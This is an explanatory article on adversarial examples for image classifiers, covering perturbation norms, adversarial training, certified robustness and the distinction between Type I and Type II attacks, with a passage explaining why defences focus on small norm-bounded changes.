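# Why defences against adversarial examples target small perturbations and not larger semantic changes

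## Classifiers, true labels and perturbation size

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has built to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In the best-known cases, an attacker changes the pixel values of a photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference, but an image classifier that had named the object correctly now names something else. Most defences assume that the attacker starts from a correctly classified input and may change it only a little. Attackers who make large changes have received much less attention, although the general definition of an adversarial example does not require the change to be small.

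### The classifier and the oracle

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one class from a fixed list. For a greyscale image, x is a list of brightness values, one per pixel. For a digit recogniser, the classes are the digits 0 to 9. Most classifiers in this literature are neural networks. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers match the labels on a large set of examples.

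Calling an answer wrong requires something to compare it with. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, use an oracle O for this purpose. The oracle is an idealised function that takes any possible input and returns its true label, or a special "not labelable" value, written ⊥, for inputs such as random noise that belong to no class. In the broadest sense, an adversarial example is any input x* that an attacker creates so that

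$$f(x^*) \neq \mathcal{O}(x^*).$$

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, adopt an equally broad verbal definition, under which an input is adversarial if an attacker designed it to cause a mistake. Neither definition includes a starting image or a limit on how far the attacker may change it.

An ordinary classifier cannot answer "not labelable", so it will assign some digit even to a picture of static. Tramèr and colleagues therefore define the goal of robust classification more narrowly, as agreement with the oracle on every input to which the oracle assigns a class. This set is still very large, and it includes strange or artificial images that would never appear in a test set but that people can easily label.

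Nobody can run the oracle as a program, so experimenters use people instead. In their study of handwritten digits, Tramèr and colleagues showed images to 40 human evaluators and accepted a new label for an altered image when at least 70% of them agreed on it. The method worked well on 100 unaltered digits. All the evaluators gave the same label to 98 of them, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two.

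### Measuring the size of a change

The narrower picture of an adversarial example dates from December 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. The same perturbation could also fool a second network trained on different data, so the effect was not an accident of one network's training. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the 2013 method as a search for the image closest to the original that the network assigns to a chosen wrong class. In a well-known picture from the 2013 paper, the network classifies a dog as an ostrich after an imperceptible perturbation is added.

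Gilmer and colleagues call this result a seed of the field's later focus on small perturbations. That focus was well established by 2021. In *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), Akhtar, Mian and colleagues counted over 3,000 papers on attacks and defences since their previous survey, which covered work up to 2018. They found that the overwhelming majority of perturbations that attackers add to images are limited in size, as measured by a mathematical norm.

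A norm assigns a single number to the size of a perturbation, that is, to the list of differences between the altered input and the original. Carlini and Wagner name three in wide use:

- The $\ell_0$ norm counts how many pixels differ, however much each one differs.
- The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square every pixel's difference, add the squares and take the square root.
- The $\ell_\infty$ norm ("l-infinity") is the largest difference at any one pixel.

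The three can rank the same changes differently. Consider a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 in all, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Suppose one attacker shifts every pixel by 0.3, making dark pixels lighter and light pixels darker. A second attacker turns a single black pixel white and leaves the other 783 unchanged.

| Change | $\ell_0$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
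| Every pixel shifted by 0.3 | 784 | 8.4 | 0.3 |
| One black pixel turned white | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The grey wash changes each of the 784 pixels by 0.3, so its $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of 784 × 0.3², which is 28 × 0.3 = 8.4. It is smaller than the other change under $\ell_\infty$ but more than eight times as large under $\ell_2$.

A defence specifies a norm and the largest perturbation it is meant to withstand, called the budget and written ε (epsilon). All the inputs within distance ε of x form the norm ball around x. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3, the first attacker's image lies inside the ball and the second attacker's lies outside. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 2, the reverse is true. A budget can also be too large to make sense. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who can change every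 pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which has no correct label.

### Robust error

Ordinary test error is an average: take many labelled examples and count the share that the classifier gets wrong. Robust error replaces each example with the worst input in its norm ball. For examples x with labels y drawn from a data distribution D,

$$\mathcal{L}_\varepsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\Delta)\neq y\}\right].$$

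In this expression, an example scores 1 if any perturbation Δ within the budget makes the classifier return something other than y, and 0 otherwise. The robust error is the average of these scores over the data, written with $\mathbb{E}$. Robust accuracy is one minus the robust error, or the share of examples that score 0. Every budget includes the zero perturbation, so robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy.

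The formula compares the classifier's answer with y, the label of the original image, rather than with the oracle's label for the altered image x + Δ. Anyone who uses it therefore assumes that no perturbation within the budget changes the true label.

Measuring the worst case rather than an average makes robust accuracy informative but hard to compute. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has less than a 0.1% chance of seeing the failure, whereas an adversary searches for it directly. But a norm ball in 784 dimensions contains far too many images to check, and for most networks nobody can find the true worst case. Researchers instead bound robust accuracy from above and below. If an attack succeeds on some share of the examples, robust accuracy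 can be no higher than the remainder. If a mathematical proof shows that no attack can succeed on some share of the examples, robust accuracy is at least that share. Most published robust accuracies are upper bounds obtained from attacks, and they fall whenever somebody finds a better attack.

### Adversarial training

The main practical defence trains the network on attacked inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had a fast way of producing them: work out, for every pixel, whether raising or lowering it would hurt the network more, then move all the pixels by ε at once in the harmful direction. Mądry and colleagues gave the method its standard form by writing it as two nested problems,

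$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

Here θ is the network's parameters and S is the perturbation set, the changes that the defender allows the attacker to make. Mądry and colleagues used an $\ell_\infty$ ball. The loss L grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct class. It replaces the all-or-nothing count in the robust error because it changes smoothly, so an algorithm can follow its slope.

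The inner problem is to find an input in the ball with high loss. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point in the ball and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moving any pixel that has changed too much back to its limit. The outer problem is to adjust the network's parameters to lower the loss on the inputs just found, with each input keeping its original label. The search is then repeated on the updated network. Over many rounds, the network learns to give one answer throughout the ball around each training image.

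On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, an ordinarily trained network classified 99.2% of the test images correctly, but only 6.4% after the one-step attack. With adversarial training at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3, the network classified 98.8% of clean images correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues tried. Accuracy was lower on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With a budget of 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, the adversarially trained network reached 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. These results are from 2017, but they show two lasting features of adversarial training. It lowers accuracy on clean images, which was 95.2% on CIFAR-10 for the same kind of network without it. It also needs a strong inner search, because at large budgets, networks trained only on one-step attacks overfitted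 to them and had no resistance to PGD.

When Mądry and colleagues restarted the PGD search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the runs ended at very similar losses, which gave some reason to trust the search. They conceded that isolated points with much higher losses might still exist where a gradient-based search would not find them.

### Certified robustness

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) calls a classifier certifiably robust if, for any input x, one can easily obtain a guarantee that its prediction is constant within some set around x, often a norm ball. Exact certification methods determine whether any perturbation within that set changes the prediction. Conservative methods either prove that none does or are inconclusive. They may be inconclusive even when no such perturbation exists, but they can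 handle larger networks.

Randomized smoothing, the technique that Cohen and colleagues analysed, wraps any existing classifier f in a new one, g. To classify an image, g adds random Gaussian noise to it many times, runs f on every noisy copy and returns the most common answer. Suppose f gives the winning class with probability at least $p_A$, and every other class with probability at most $p_B$. Then g returns the same class for every perturbation whose $\ell_2$ norm is below

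$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where σ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, the certified radius is about 0.64. The reasoning is that shifting the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap so heavily that a clear majority cannot flip. In practice one has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee holds with a very high chosen probability rather than with certainty.

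On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 and for 12% at a radius of 3. A radius of 1 is enough to change one pixel across the full brightness range, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255 each. The theorem guarantees a constant prediction inside the ball but nothing outside it. It covers only the classifier's predictions, so it cannot show that people would give every image in the ball the same label.

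### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Most defences have no certificate, and the evidence for them is that certain attacks failed. A fixed attack is an existing algorithm that a tester runs with its usual settings, whatever the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of how it works. The attacker is limited only by the threat model, which is the set of stated assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. In most of this literature the threat model includes the budget ε, so an adaptive attacker still has to stay inside the norm ball.

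Defensive distillation, an early defence, trains a second network to imitate the softened outputs of a first. It cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner designed three new attacks, one for each of the norms above, and all three succeeded every time against it. Many defences fail because of what Carlini and colleagues call gradient masking. They spoil the slope information that a search such as PGD relies on, but leave the harmful inputs in the ball. An attacker who knows this can switch to a different loss, or estimate the slope from the classifier's outputs on repeated queries.

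Measured robustness also depends on how the results of different attacks are combined. Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on half of the test images, but on opposite halves. Robust accuracy is 50% against each attack alone, but a real attacker would use whichever one works on each image, reducing it to 0%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* therefore recommends scoring each image by the best attack against it.

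By 2020 nearly all new defences came with some adaptive evaluation, up from about a third in 2018, but this was not enough. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them, though the designers had already tested almost all of them adaptively. The new attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers, but each had to be tuned to its target, and no single attack would have worked on all thirteen. In every case the designers had claimed robustness only within a norm budget, and Tramèr and colleagues tested each defence under its claimed threat model.

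Adversarial training and randomized smoothing have held up better under this kind of testing, but both have limits. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training still resists attack in practice, but scales poorly to larger models and does not carry over from one threat model to another. It also reports that the radii smoothing can certify are typically smaller than perturbations people fail to notice.

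## The difference between Type I, Type II and unrestricted attacks

*Adversarial Attack Type I* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two ways an attacker can make a classifier disagree with people. A Type I attack changes the input's true label while the classifier's answer stays the same, and a Type II attack changes the answer while the true label stays the same. Most published attacks and defences, including adversarial training and randomized smoothing, concern Type II.

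Both attacks start from an input x that the classifier labels correctly, so f(x) = O(x), and produce an altered input x′. The conditions on x′ are

$$\text{Type II:}\quad f(x')\neq f(x)\ \text{ and }\ \mathcal{O}(x')=\mathcal{O}(x),$$

$$\text{Type I:}\quad f(x')=f(x)\ \text{ and }\ \mathcal{O}(x')\neq\mathcal{O}(x).$$

In either case f(x′) differs from O(x′), so x′ is an adversarial example in the broadest sense. Neither definition includes a norm or a budget. Tang and colleagues note that some authors replace the condition on the true label in the Type II definition with a limit on the distance between x and x′, because an x′ close enough to x will have the same true label. This makes the Type II attack norm-bounded.

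Tang and colleagues illustrate both attacks with a digit classifier that has 98.64% test accuracy and a handwritten 3 that it classifies correctly. In the Type II attack, the image changes so slightly that any human reader still sees a 3, but the classifier returns 8. The Type I attack changes the digit into an 8, and the classifier still returns 3. Random noise will not turn one digit into another, so they search the latent space of a generative model for Type I examples.

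### Where the names come from

In statistics, a Type I error is a false positive and a Type II error is a false negative. Tang and colleagues treat the class of the starting image as positive and all other classes as negative. For the handwritten 3, "positive" means "is a 3", so the perturbed 3 that the classifier calls an 8 is a false negative, and the 8 that it still calls a 3 is a false positive.

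*Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) had already sorted attacks by these two errors, but in its malware example the positive class is always malware. A false positive attack makes the detector flag a harmless program, and a false negative attack gets malware past it. According to *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022), false alarms in an intrusion detection system can trigger damaging responses, such as deleting important information, whereas a false negative leaves the intruder undetected.

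The two conventions can classify the same attack in opposite ways. Suppose an attacker adds malicious code to a harmless program and the detector still returns "harmless". This is a Type I attack as Tang and colleagues define it, because the true label has changed but the detector's output has not. The detector's owner, however, would count the missed malware as a false negative.

Tang and colleagues argue for studying both errors using the example of a function that returns the same class for every input. It is immune to Type II attacks because no attacker can change its output, but it is useless as a classifier. But its robust accuracy would also be low, since always returning 3 would be correct for only about 10% of images if the ten digits were equally common. The argument is stronger against a classifier that labels the test images correctly but keeps the same output over too wide a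 region around each of them.

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues call the same two failures sensitivity and invariance. They call a change to the input "semantic" if it alters the true label and "nuisance" if it does not. A classifier is too sensitive if nuisance changes alter its answer, and too invariant if semantic changes do not. Tramèr and colleagues use the same vocabulary, so a "sensitivity adversarial example" corresponds closely to Type II and an "invariance adversarial example" to Type I. However, Jacobsen and colleagues' definition of invariance can be stricter, because it lets an experimenter require that all the network's output scores, or even the activity of a hidden layer, stay the same, and not only the winning class.

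### Unnecessary and missing features

Tang and colleagues trace the two attacks to different faults in what a classifier has learned, one involving unnecessary features and the other missing features. An unnecessary feature of the input affects the classifier's answer but has no bearing on the true label, while a missing feature helps determine the true label but does not affect the classifier's answer.

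In the simplest illustration, each input has three coordinates. The oracle assigns the label using the first and second, but a trained classifier reaches 100% accuracy on the training data using the first and third. The classifier therefore relies on an unnecessary feature, the third coordinate, and is missing a necessary one, the second.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Let the oracle return "positive" when $x_1+x_2>0$ and the classifier when $x_1+x_3>0$. If all the training points lie near (1, 1, 1) or (−1, −1, −1), the two rules agree on every one of them. Now start from (1, 1, 1):

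- Moving to (1, 1, −2) leaves the oracle's sum at 2 but lowers the classifier's to −1. The answer changes and the true label does not, so this is a Type II attack.
- Moving to (1, −2, 1) lowers the oracle's sum to −1 but leaves the classifier's at 2. The true label changes and the answer does not, so this is a Type I attack.

Both moves are exactly 3 units long.

Jacobsen and colleagues argue that training leaves features out because the usual loss, cross-entropy, measures only how well a network predicts the labels. Once a few features are enough for that, using others lowers the loss very little. In one experiment, they added a single pixel to each MNIST training image, in a position that indicated the digit. A standard network trained on these images made no errors on them. On test images without the extra pixel, its error rate was 73.8%, although the handwriting was just as legible. Random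 guessing would give 90%. The network relied on an unnecessary feature, the added pixel, and much of the digit's shape was a missing feature.

Tang and colleagues concede that features in real images overlap and do not line up with separate coordinates, but they still expect defences against one type of attack to give little protection against the other. They also warn that removing unnecessary features as a defence might make Type I attacks easier. Tramèr and colleagues later demonstrated a trade-off of this kind on MNIST.

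### The sphere example

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) introduces a task on which researchers can check the idea of a missing feature exactly. Every input is a point on one of two spheres with the same centre, in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and the classifier has to say which sphere the point is on. The true label depends only on the point's distance from the centre, so no human judges are needed.

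One of their classifiers is a small network whose hidden units square their inputs. Its score always reduces to the form

$$s(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2-1,$$

where z is a rotated copy of x with the same length, and the coefficients $\alpha_i$ come from training. A positive score means "outer sphere". If the radii are 1 and R, the network is perfect only when every coefficient lies between 1/R² and 1. A coefficient above 1 produces errors on the inner sphere, and one below 1/R² produces errors on the outer sphere. After training on a million points in 500 dimensions, more than 300 of the 500 coefficients were outside this range. Gilmer and colleagues nevertheless found no errors among 20 million random test points, because on a typical point the coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out.

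A missing feature corresponds to a coefficient of zero. Tang and colleagues guaranteed some zero coefficients by using 100 dimensions but only 90 hidden units, so at least ten of the rotated coordinates could not affect the score. Their spheres had radii of 0.8 and 1.0. After training on 64 million random points, the network misclassified fewer than 1 in 10,000 test points.

A Type I attack on this network needs no search. The squared coordinates of any point on the inner sphere add up to 0.8² = 0.64. The attacker keeps the 90 coordinates that the network uses and enlarges the other ten until

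$$\sum_{i=91}^{100} z_i'^2 \;=\; 1-\sum_{i=1}^{90} z_i^2.$$

The squares of all 100 coordinates now add up to 1, so the new point lies on the outer sphere and its true label has changed. The score depends only on the first 90 coordinates, so it stays the same. The attack therefore works from every inner point that the network classifies correctly.

At a typical inner point, the squares of the 90 visible coordinates add up to about 0.576 and those of the ten invisible coordinates to about 0.064. To reach the outer sphere, the attacker has to raise the invisible total to 0.424, for example by setting each of the ten coordinates to about 0.206. Tang and colleagues' printed formula sets each of them to $\sqrt{(1-0.8^2)/10}$, or about 0.190, which reaches the outer sphere only if the ten coordinates began at zero. From a typical point, it ends slightly short, about 0.97 from the centre. Their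 argument still holds with the corrected formula.

The change does not have to be especially large. If the attacker stretches the ten invisible coordinates by the same factor, the point moves by about 0.40. The shortest possible move between the spheres is 0.2, and a random point on one sphere is typically about 1.28 from a random point on the other.

Ignoring even one coordinate can make a classifier vulnerable. Jacobsen and colleagues tested a classifier that measures a point's length without the last coordinate, and found that it could reach perfect accuracy on the spheres task. But an attacker can move every inner point to the outer sphere by changing only that coordinate, which leaves the classifier's answer the same and reduces its accuracy to chance.

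### How large the change is and whether the label changes

Large and small changes to an input can each either alter its true label or preserve it. A large change therefore does not by itself make an attack Type I, although the subtitle of Tang and colleagues' paper, "Cheat Classifiers by Significant Changes", may suggest that it does.

| Size of change | True label | Model's answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
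| Small | Kept | Changes (Type II) | After an imperceptible perturbation, a network classifies a dog as an ostrich |
| Small | Altered | Stays (Type I) | Changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, but the model still returns 3 |
| Large | Kept | Changes (Type II) | An attacker puts up a new stop sign with different lettering, which drivers recognise and the classifier does not |
| Large | Altered | Stays (Type I) | An attacker turns a man's face into a woman's, but a face recogniser still matches it to the man |

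The small Type I example comes from Tramèr and colleagues. The 20 pixels make up less than 3% of an MNIST image, so the change is small under the $\ell_0$ norm, though not necessarily under the $\ell_\infty$ norm. People can tell whether a digit is still a 3 without choosing a norm.

The stop sign is a hypothetical case from *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Shu and colleagues, 2018). An attacker who can put stickers on an existing sign could just as well replace it with a custom-made one in a different size and font. The new sign could be far from the original in any norm, and every driver would still recognise it as a stop sign. The paper defines an unrestricted adversarial example as any image that people can label but that the classifier labels differently. This definition covers all four rows of the table because it doesn't limit the size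 of the change or depend on whether the true label of a starting image changed.

Later work has sometimes merged the two questions. *Hiding Visual Information via Obfuscating Adversarial Perturbations* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes a Type I attack as the search for the input that differs most from the original while the model's output stays the same. The formula includes distance and output but not the true label. This suits the paper's purpose, which is to store face photographs in a form that people cannot recognise but a face recognition system can still match. As a definition of an attack, however, it also covers inputs that the model classifies correctly. For example, shifting a handwritten 3 several pixels to the side changes most of the pixels in the stroke, but the digit is still a 3 and a model that returns 3 is right.

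Tang and colleagues make the same substitution in one of their own experiments, where they require only that the altered image be at least a set distance from the original in a generative model's latent space. They describe this as a special case of their definition, with a naive distance-based classifier in place of the oracle. They use a long distance as a proxy for a different label, just as Type II attacks use a norm bound to keep the distance short as a proxy for the same label.

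### Images with no true label

Some images have no true label to keep or change. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced "fooling images", which people cannot recognise as anything but which a network assigns to a familiar class with near certainty. Their evolutionary algorithm starts with random images, alters them at random, and keeps whichever image the network scores highest for each class. For a network trained on MNIST, fewer than 50 rounds produced unrecognisable images that the network assigned to each digit class with at least 99.99% confidence.

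Networks trained on larger photographs were harder to fool. When each pixel evolved separately, the median confidence across the 1,000 ImageNet classes was only 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, although images for 45 classes still reached 99%. An image format that favoured regular patterns raised the median to 88.11% in 5,000 rounds. These patterned images often contained fragments of the target class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. Many repeated one fragment, and removing the extra copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues inferred that such networks tend to learn local details and not the overall structure of an object, which would be a missing feature in Tang and colleagues' terms.

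Nguyen and colleagues call these images false positives, and Yuan and colleagues list unrecognisable images under Type I error. There are two good reasons to keep them separate from Type I attacks. Evolution starts from noise, so there is no correctly classified input whose label the attacker could change, and the finished image has no true class. Tramèr and colleagues exclude such images from their definition by requiring that the altered input still have a label. Song and colleagues gave their human judges an "N/A" button for the same purpose. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) also treats fooling examples and adversarial examples as separate concepts.

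It is a borderline case when an attacker degrades a real photograph of a lion into static and the network still returns "lion". This meets Tang and colleagues' conditions for a Type I attack if "not labelable" counts as a different value of the oracle, but it does not meet the stricter conditions of Tramèr and colleagues.

### Ordinary errors and images made from scratch

A classifier with 98.64% accuracy gets about 136 of every 10,000 test images wrong. Suppose one of them is an 8 that it classifies as a 3. Nobody designed that image to cause a mistake, so it is not an adversarial example under the usual definitions. But an attacker asked to carry out a Type I attack on any correctly classified 3 can submit this 8. The classifier labels both images as 3, and the true label has changed from 3 to 8, so the attack meets both conditions.

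Tramèr and colleagues regard Type I attacks without a size limit as trivial, because a single 8 misclassified as a 3 is enough to attack every 3 in the test set. The resulting 100% success rate would show only that the classifier sometimes errs. They therefore add a third condition, that x′ lie within ε of x. The same trick works for Type II attacks. An attacker who starts from a correctly classified 8 can submit the misclassified 8, which changes the classifier's answer but not the true label. Jacobsen and colleagues make the general point that unrestricted adversarial examples are hard to formalise beyond test error.

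Tang and colleagues require the attacker to generate x′ from x, but this does not formally rule out returning the same stored error for every image in a class, because that lookup is also a function of x. An experimenter therefore has to judge whether x′ depends on anything in x besides its class. Song and colleagues encountered this problem in practice. They found it necessary to tie each search to its own random starting point in the latent space, because otherwise every search for a given class might arrive at the same image.

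When an attacker makes an image from scratch, as Song and colleagues do with a generative model, there is no original input x. The conditions that compare f(x′) with f(x) and O(x′) with O(x) therefore don't apply, and the only remaining condition is f(x′) ≠ O(x′), which is ordinary classification error. Jacobsen and colleagues show that, without a size limit, the two types describe the same inputs relative to different reference points. If the classifier wrongly assigns label b to an input x* whose true label is a, then x* is a Type II example relative to a correctly classified input of class a, because the true label is the same but the classifier's answer differs. It is also a Type I example relative to a correctly classified input of class b, because the classifier's answer is the same but the true label differs.

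Tang and colleagues anticipated the objection that each type of attack can produce the other's results. They accept that an ordinary Type II attack on a correctly classified 8 can produce an 8 that the classifier labels as a 3. They reply that this attack starts from a different image, whereas a Type I attack has to start from the given 3. The distinction between the two tasks is sound, since someone who wants to alter a particular person's photograph cannot substitute another, but it does not establish that there are two kinds of wrong answer.

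In their own sphere network, one fault can allow both types of attack. They report that Type II examples are hard to find for this network, but they are possible from the outer sphere because the network does not use ten of the coordinates. At a typical outer point, the squares of the 90 coordinates it does use add up to about 0.9. An attacker can shift some of that total into the unused coordinates, keeping the overall sum at 1, until the used part is as small as it would be for an inner point. The network's answer then changes, although the true label does not. If the network weights the 90 coordinates equally, this takes a move of roughly 0.3, which is shorter than the typical Type I move of 0.40 from the inner sphere. The link from missing features to Type I attacks and from unnecessary features to Type II attacks therefore holds for changes along a single feature, as in the three-coordinate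 illustration, but can fail when several features change together.

A size limit makes the starting point matter again. If the misclassified 8 is close to another 8 but far from every 3, only the Type II description still applies. Tramèr and colleagues state the general rule that if no perturbation of size ε or less changes the true label of x, every adversarial example in the norm ball of radius ε around x is Type II.

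## Why a norm bound made defences easier to build and test

If a norm bound is small enough to preserve the true label, a defender has only Type II attacks to resist, and those attacks become much easier to study. Gilmer and colleagues write that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who popularised the bound, meant norm-bounded adversarial examples to be a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would generalise to other problems. This account is first-hand, because Ian Goodfellow also co-wrote the paper by Gilmer and colleagues.

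By July 2018 the toy problem had become the standard one. Gilmer and colleagues inferred a common set of rules from how defence papers ran their tests, and found these rules in well over fifty recent papers. Under the rules, the attacker receives a random example from the data, may add a perturbation with a norm of at most ε, and wins if the classifier errs. The best defences optimised the norm-bounded metric directly, and their robustness did not seem to carry over to other kinds of attack, despite earlier hopes that it would.

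Four properties of a small norm ball explain much of its appeal:

1. A small enough change keeps the true label, so nobody has to label the altered inputs.
2. A gradient-based search can explore the ball, so training can include something close to the worst case.
3. The ball has a simple shape, so researchers can sometimes prove that a classifier's answer is constant across it.
4. Each budget yields one number, so papers can compete on a shared benchmark.

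### Labels for altered images

Training and testing both require a label for every image, and adversarial training constantly creates new images. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, trained each of their adversarially trained MNIST models for 10 passes over the 60,000 training images, so each model learned from about 600,000 altered digits. Nobody looked at these digits to label them, because each kept the label of the digit it came from. Gilmer and colleagues describe this as label propagation, in which a person labels one image and every image in the norm ball around it gets the same label.

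A norm bound also saves testers from having to relabel each altered image. Brown and Olsson (2018), in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, observe that when researchers make only small changes to labelled images, they can assume that the labels stay the same. Testers rarely check image by image that people would still give the same label. They rely instead on conventional limits on perturbation size, which researchers chose to be small enough to preserve the label.

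Without a bound, an altered image may belong to any class or to none, and only the oracle can determine which. Tramèr and colleagues say this is why researchers moved from the broad definition of an adversarial example to the small-perturbation version. They faced the same problem when they studied changes that alter the true label. Because human labels were so expensive, they made one set of attack images and used it against every model, although a separate attack on each model would have been a harder test.

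### Why a better distance would not solve the problem

A defender might hope to keep inherited labels and still allow large changes, by replacing the norm with a distance that matches human judgement. Tramèr and colleagues define what such a distance would have to do. It is aligned with the oracle if every input with the same true label as x is closer to x than any input with a different true label. In symbols, for every x, and for all $x_1$ and $x_2$ with $\mathcal{O}(x_1)=\mathcal{O}(x)$ and $\mathcal{O}(x_2)\neq\mathcal{O}(x)$,

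$$\mathrm{dist}(x,x_1)<\mathrm{dist}(x,x_2).$$

If a distance measure matched the meaning of images, a defender could draw a ball around a handwritten 3 that contained every other 3, however shifted or restyled, and no other digit.

Pixel norms do not always match human judgements of how similar two images are. Suppose a 3 is drawn in pure black and white and is 20 rows tall. Moving it sideways by one pixel changes at least two pixels in each row, one where ink appears and one where it disappears, so at least 40 in total. Tramèr and colleagues turned a 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. If 20 are enough here too, the 5 is closer to the original than the shifted 3 is, under both the $\ell_0$ norm (20 against at least 40) and the $\ell_2$ norm (at most 4.5 against at least 6.3). The same mismatch occurs in photographs. Tramèr and colleagues covered a goldfinch with a pineapple using a perturbation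 with an $\ell_2$ norm of 19, whereas random noise of the same norm was imperceptible.

They also prove that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a classifier that always agrees with the oracle, because anyone who has one can easily make the other.

Suppose first that the distance is aligned. Collect one labelled example of each class and call them $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_C$. To classify a new input x, measure its distance to each example and return the label of the nearest. If the true label of x is y, then $\alpha_y$ has the same true label as x and none of the other examples does. Alignment therefore gives

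$$\mathrm{dist}(x,\alpha_y)<\mathrm{dist}(x,\alpha_j)\quad\text{for every } j\neq y,$$

so the nearest example always has the correct label. With an aligned distance, ten labelled images would be enough to classify every recognisable digit without error.

Suppose instead that a classifier f is perfect, so that f(x) = O(x) for every x. Let the distance between two inputs be 0 when f puts them in the same class and 1 when it puts them in different classes. This distance is aligned because every input with the same true label as x is at distance 0 from x, and every other input is at distance 1. It is crude, since two different images of a 3 are at distance 0 from each other, but the definition allows that. Adding a small enough multiple of the ordinary pixel distance would separate them while still keeping inputs with the same label as x closer to x than inputs with a different label.

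A defender who had an aligned distance would therefore have a perfect classifier and need no defence. Despite the lemma, imperfect distances can still be useful. Alignment must hold for all inputs, however far apart, while a defender with a small budget needs only a ball in which the true label is constant. A small norm ball can meet that weaker condition even though the norm is misaligned. But as the defender enlarges the ball to include more of the changes that keep the label, it also starts to include changes that alter the label.

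Learned measures of similarity are an obvious compromise, but Gilmer and colleagues note that some of the best existing proxies for whether two images have similar content are deep neural networks. A tester who used one to judge attacks would be relying on the kind of model whose reliability is in doubt.

### Searching for the worst case

Adversarial training has to find a damaging perturbation for each training image, over and over, so the search must be cheap. One round of projected gradient descent, the usual method, is

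$$x^{(k+1)}=P_S\!\left(x^{(k)}+\eta\,\nabla L(x^{(k)})\right),$$

where η is the step size, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and $P_S$ is the projection, the operation that returns the nearest point in the perturbation set S. As Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out, there is an exact formula for the projection onto an $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ ball.

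Both formulas are simple and take far less computation than the gradient. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3, a pixel that has risen from 0.5 to 0.9 drops to 0.8. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 2, a perturbation whose norm has grown to 4 is halved at every pixel.

If the attacker has no bound, the same search could gradually redraw a 3 as a real 8, which would raise the loss because the network would correctly stop answering 3. Training on that image, still labelled 3, would then teach the network to call an 8 a 3. To avoid this, the search would have to stop where people stop seeing a 3, and nobody has a formula for that border. Gilmer and colleagues make the same point more generally, writing that no obvious function can decide whether a changed image has kept its content.

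Even with a norm bound, researchers rely on approximate searches for the worst perturbation, because finding it exactly is NP-hard in general. No known algorithm can solve every such problem in a reasonable time as networks grow. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defences that later work had shown to be less robust than their designers reported.

### Proofs about a simple set

The shape of the norm ball also makes proofs possible, as a very simple classifier shows. Let it add up the pixel values $x_i$ with weights $w_i$ and a constant b,

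$$s(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i+b,$$

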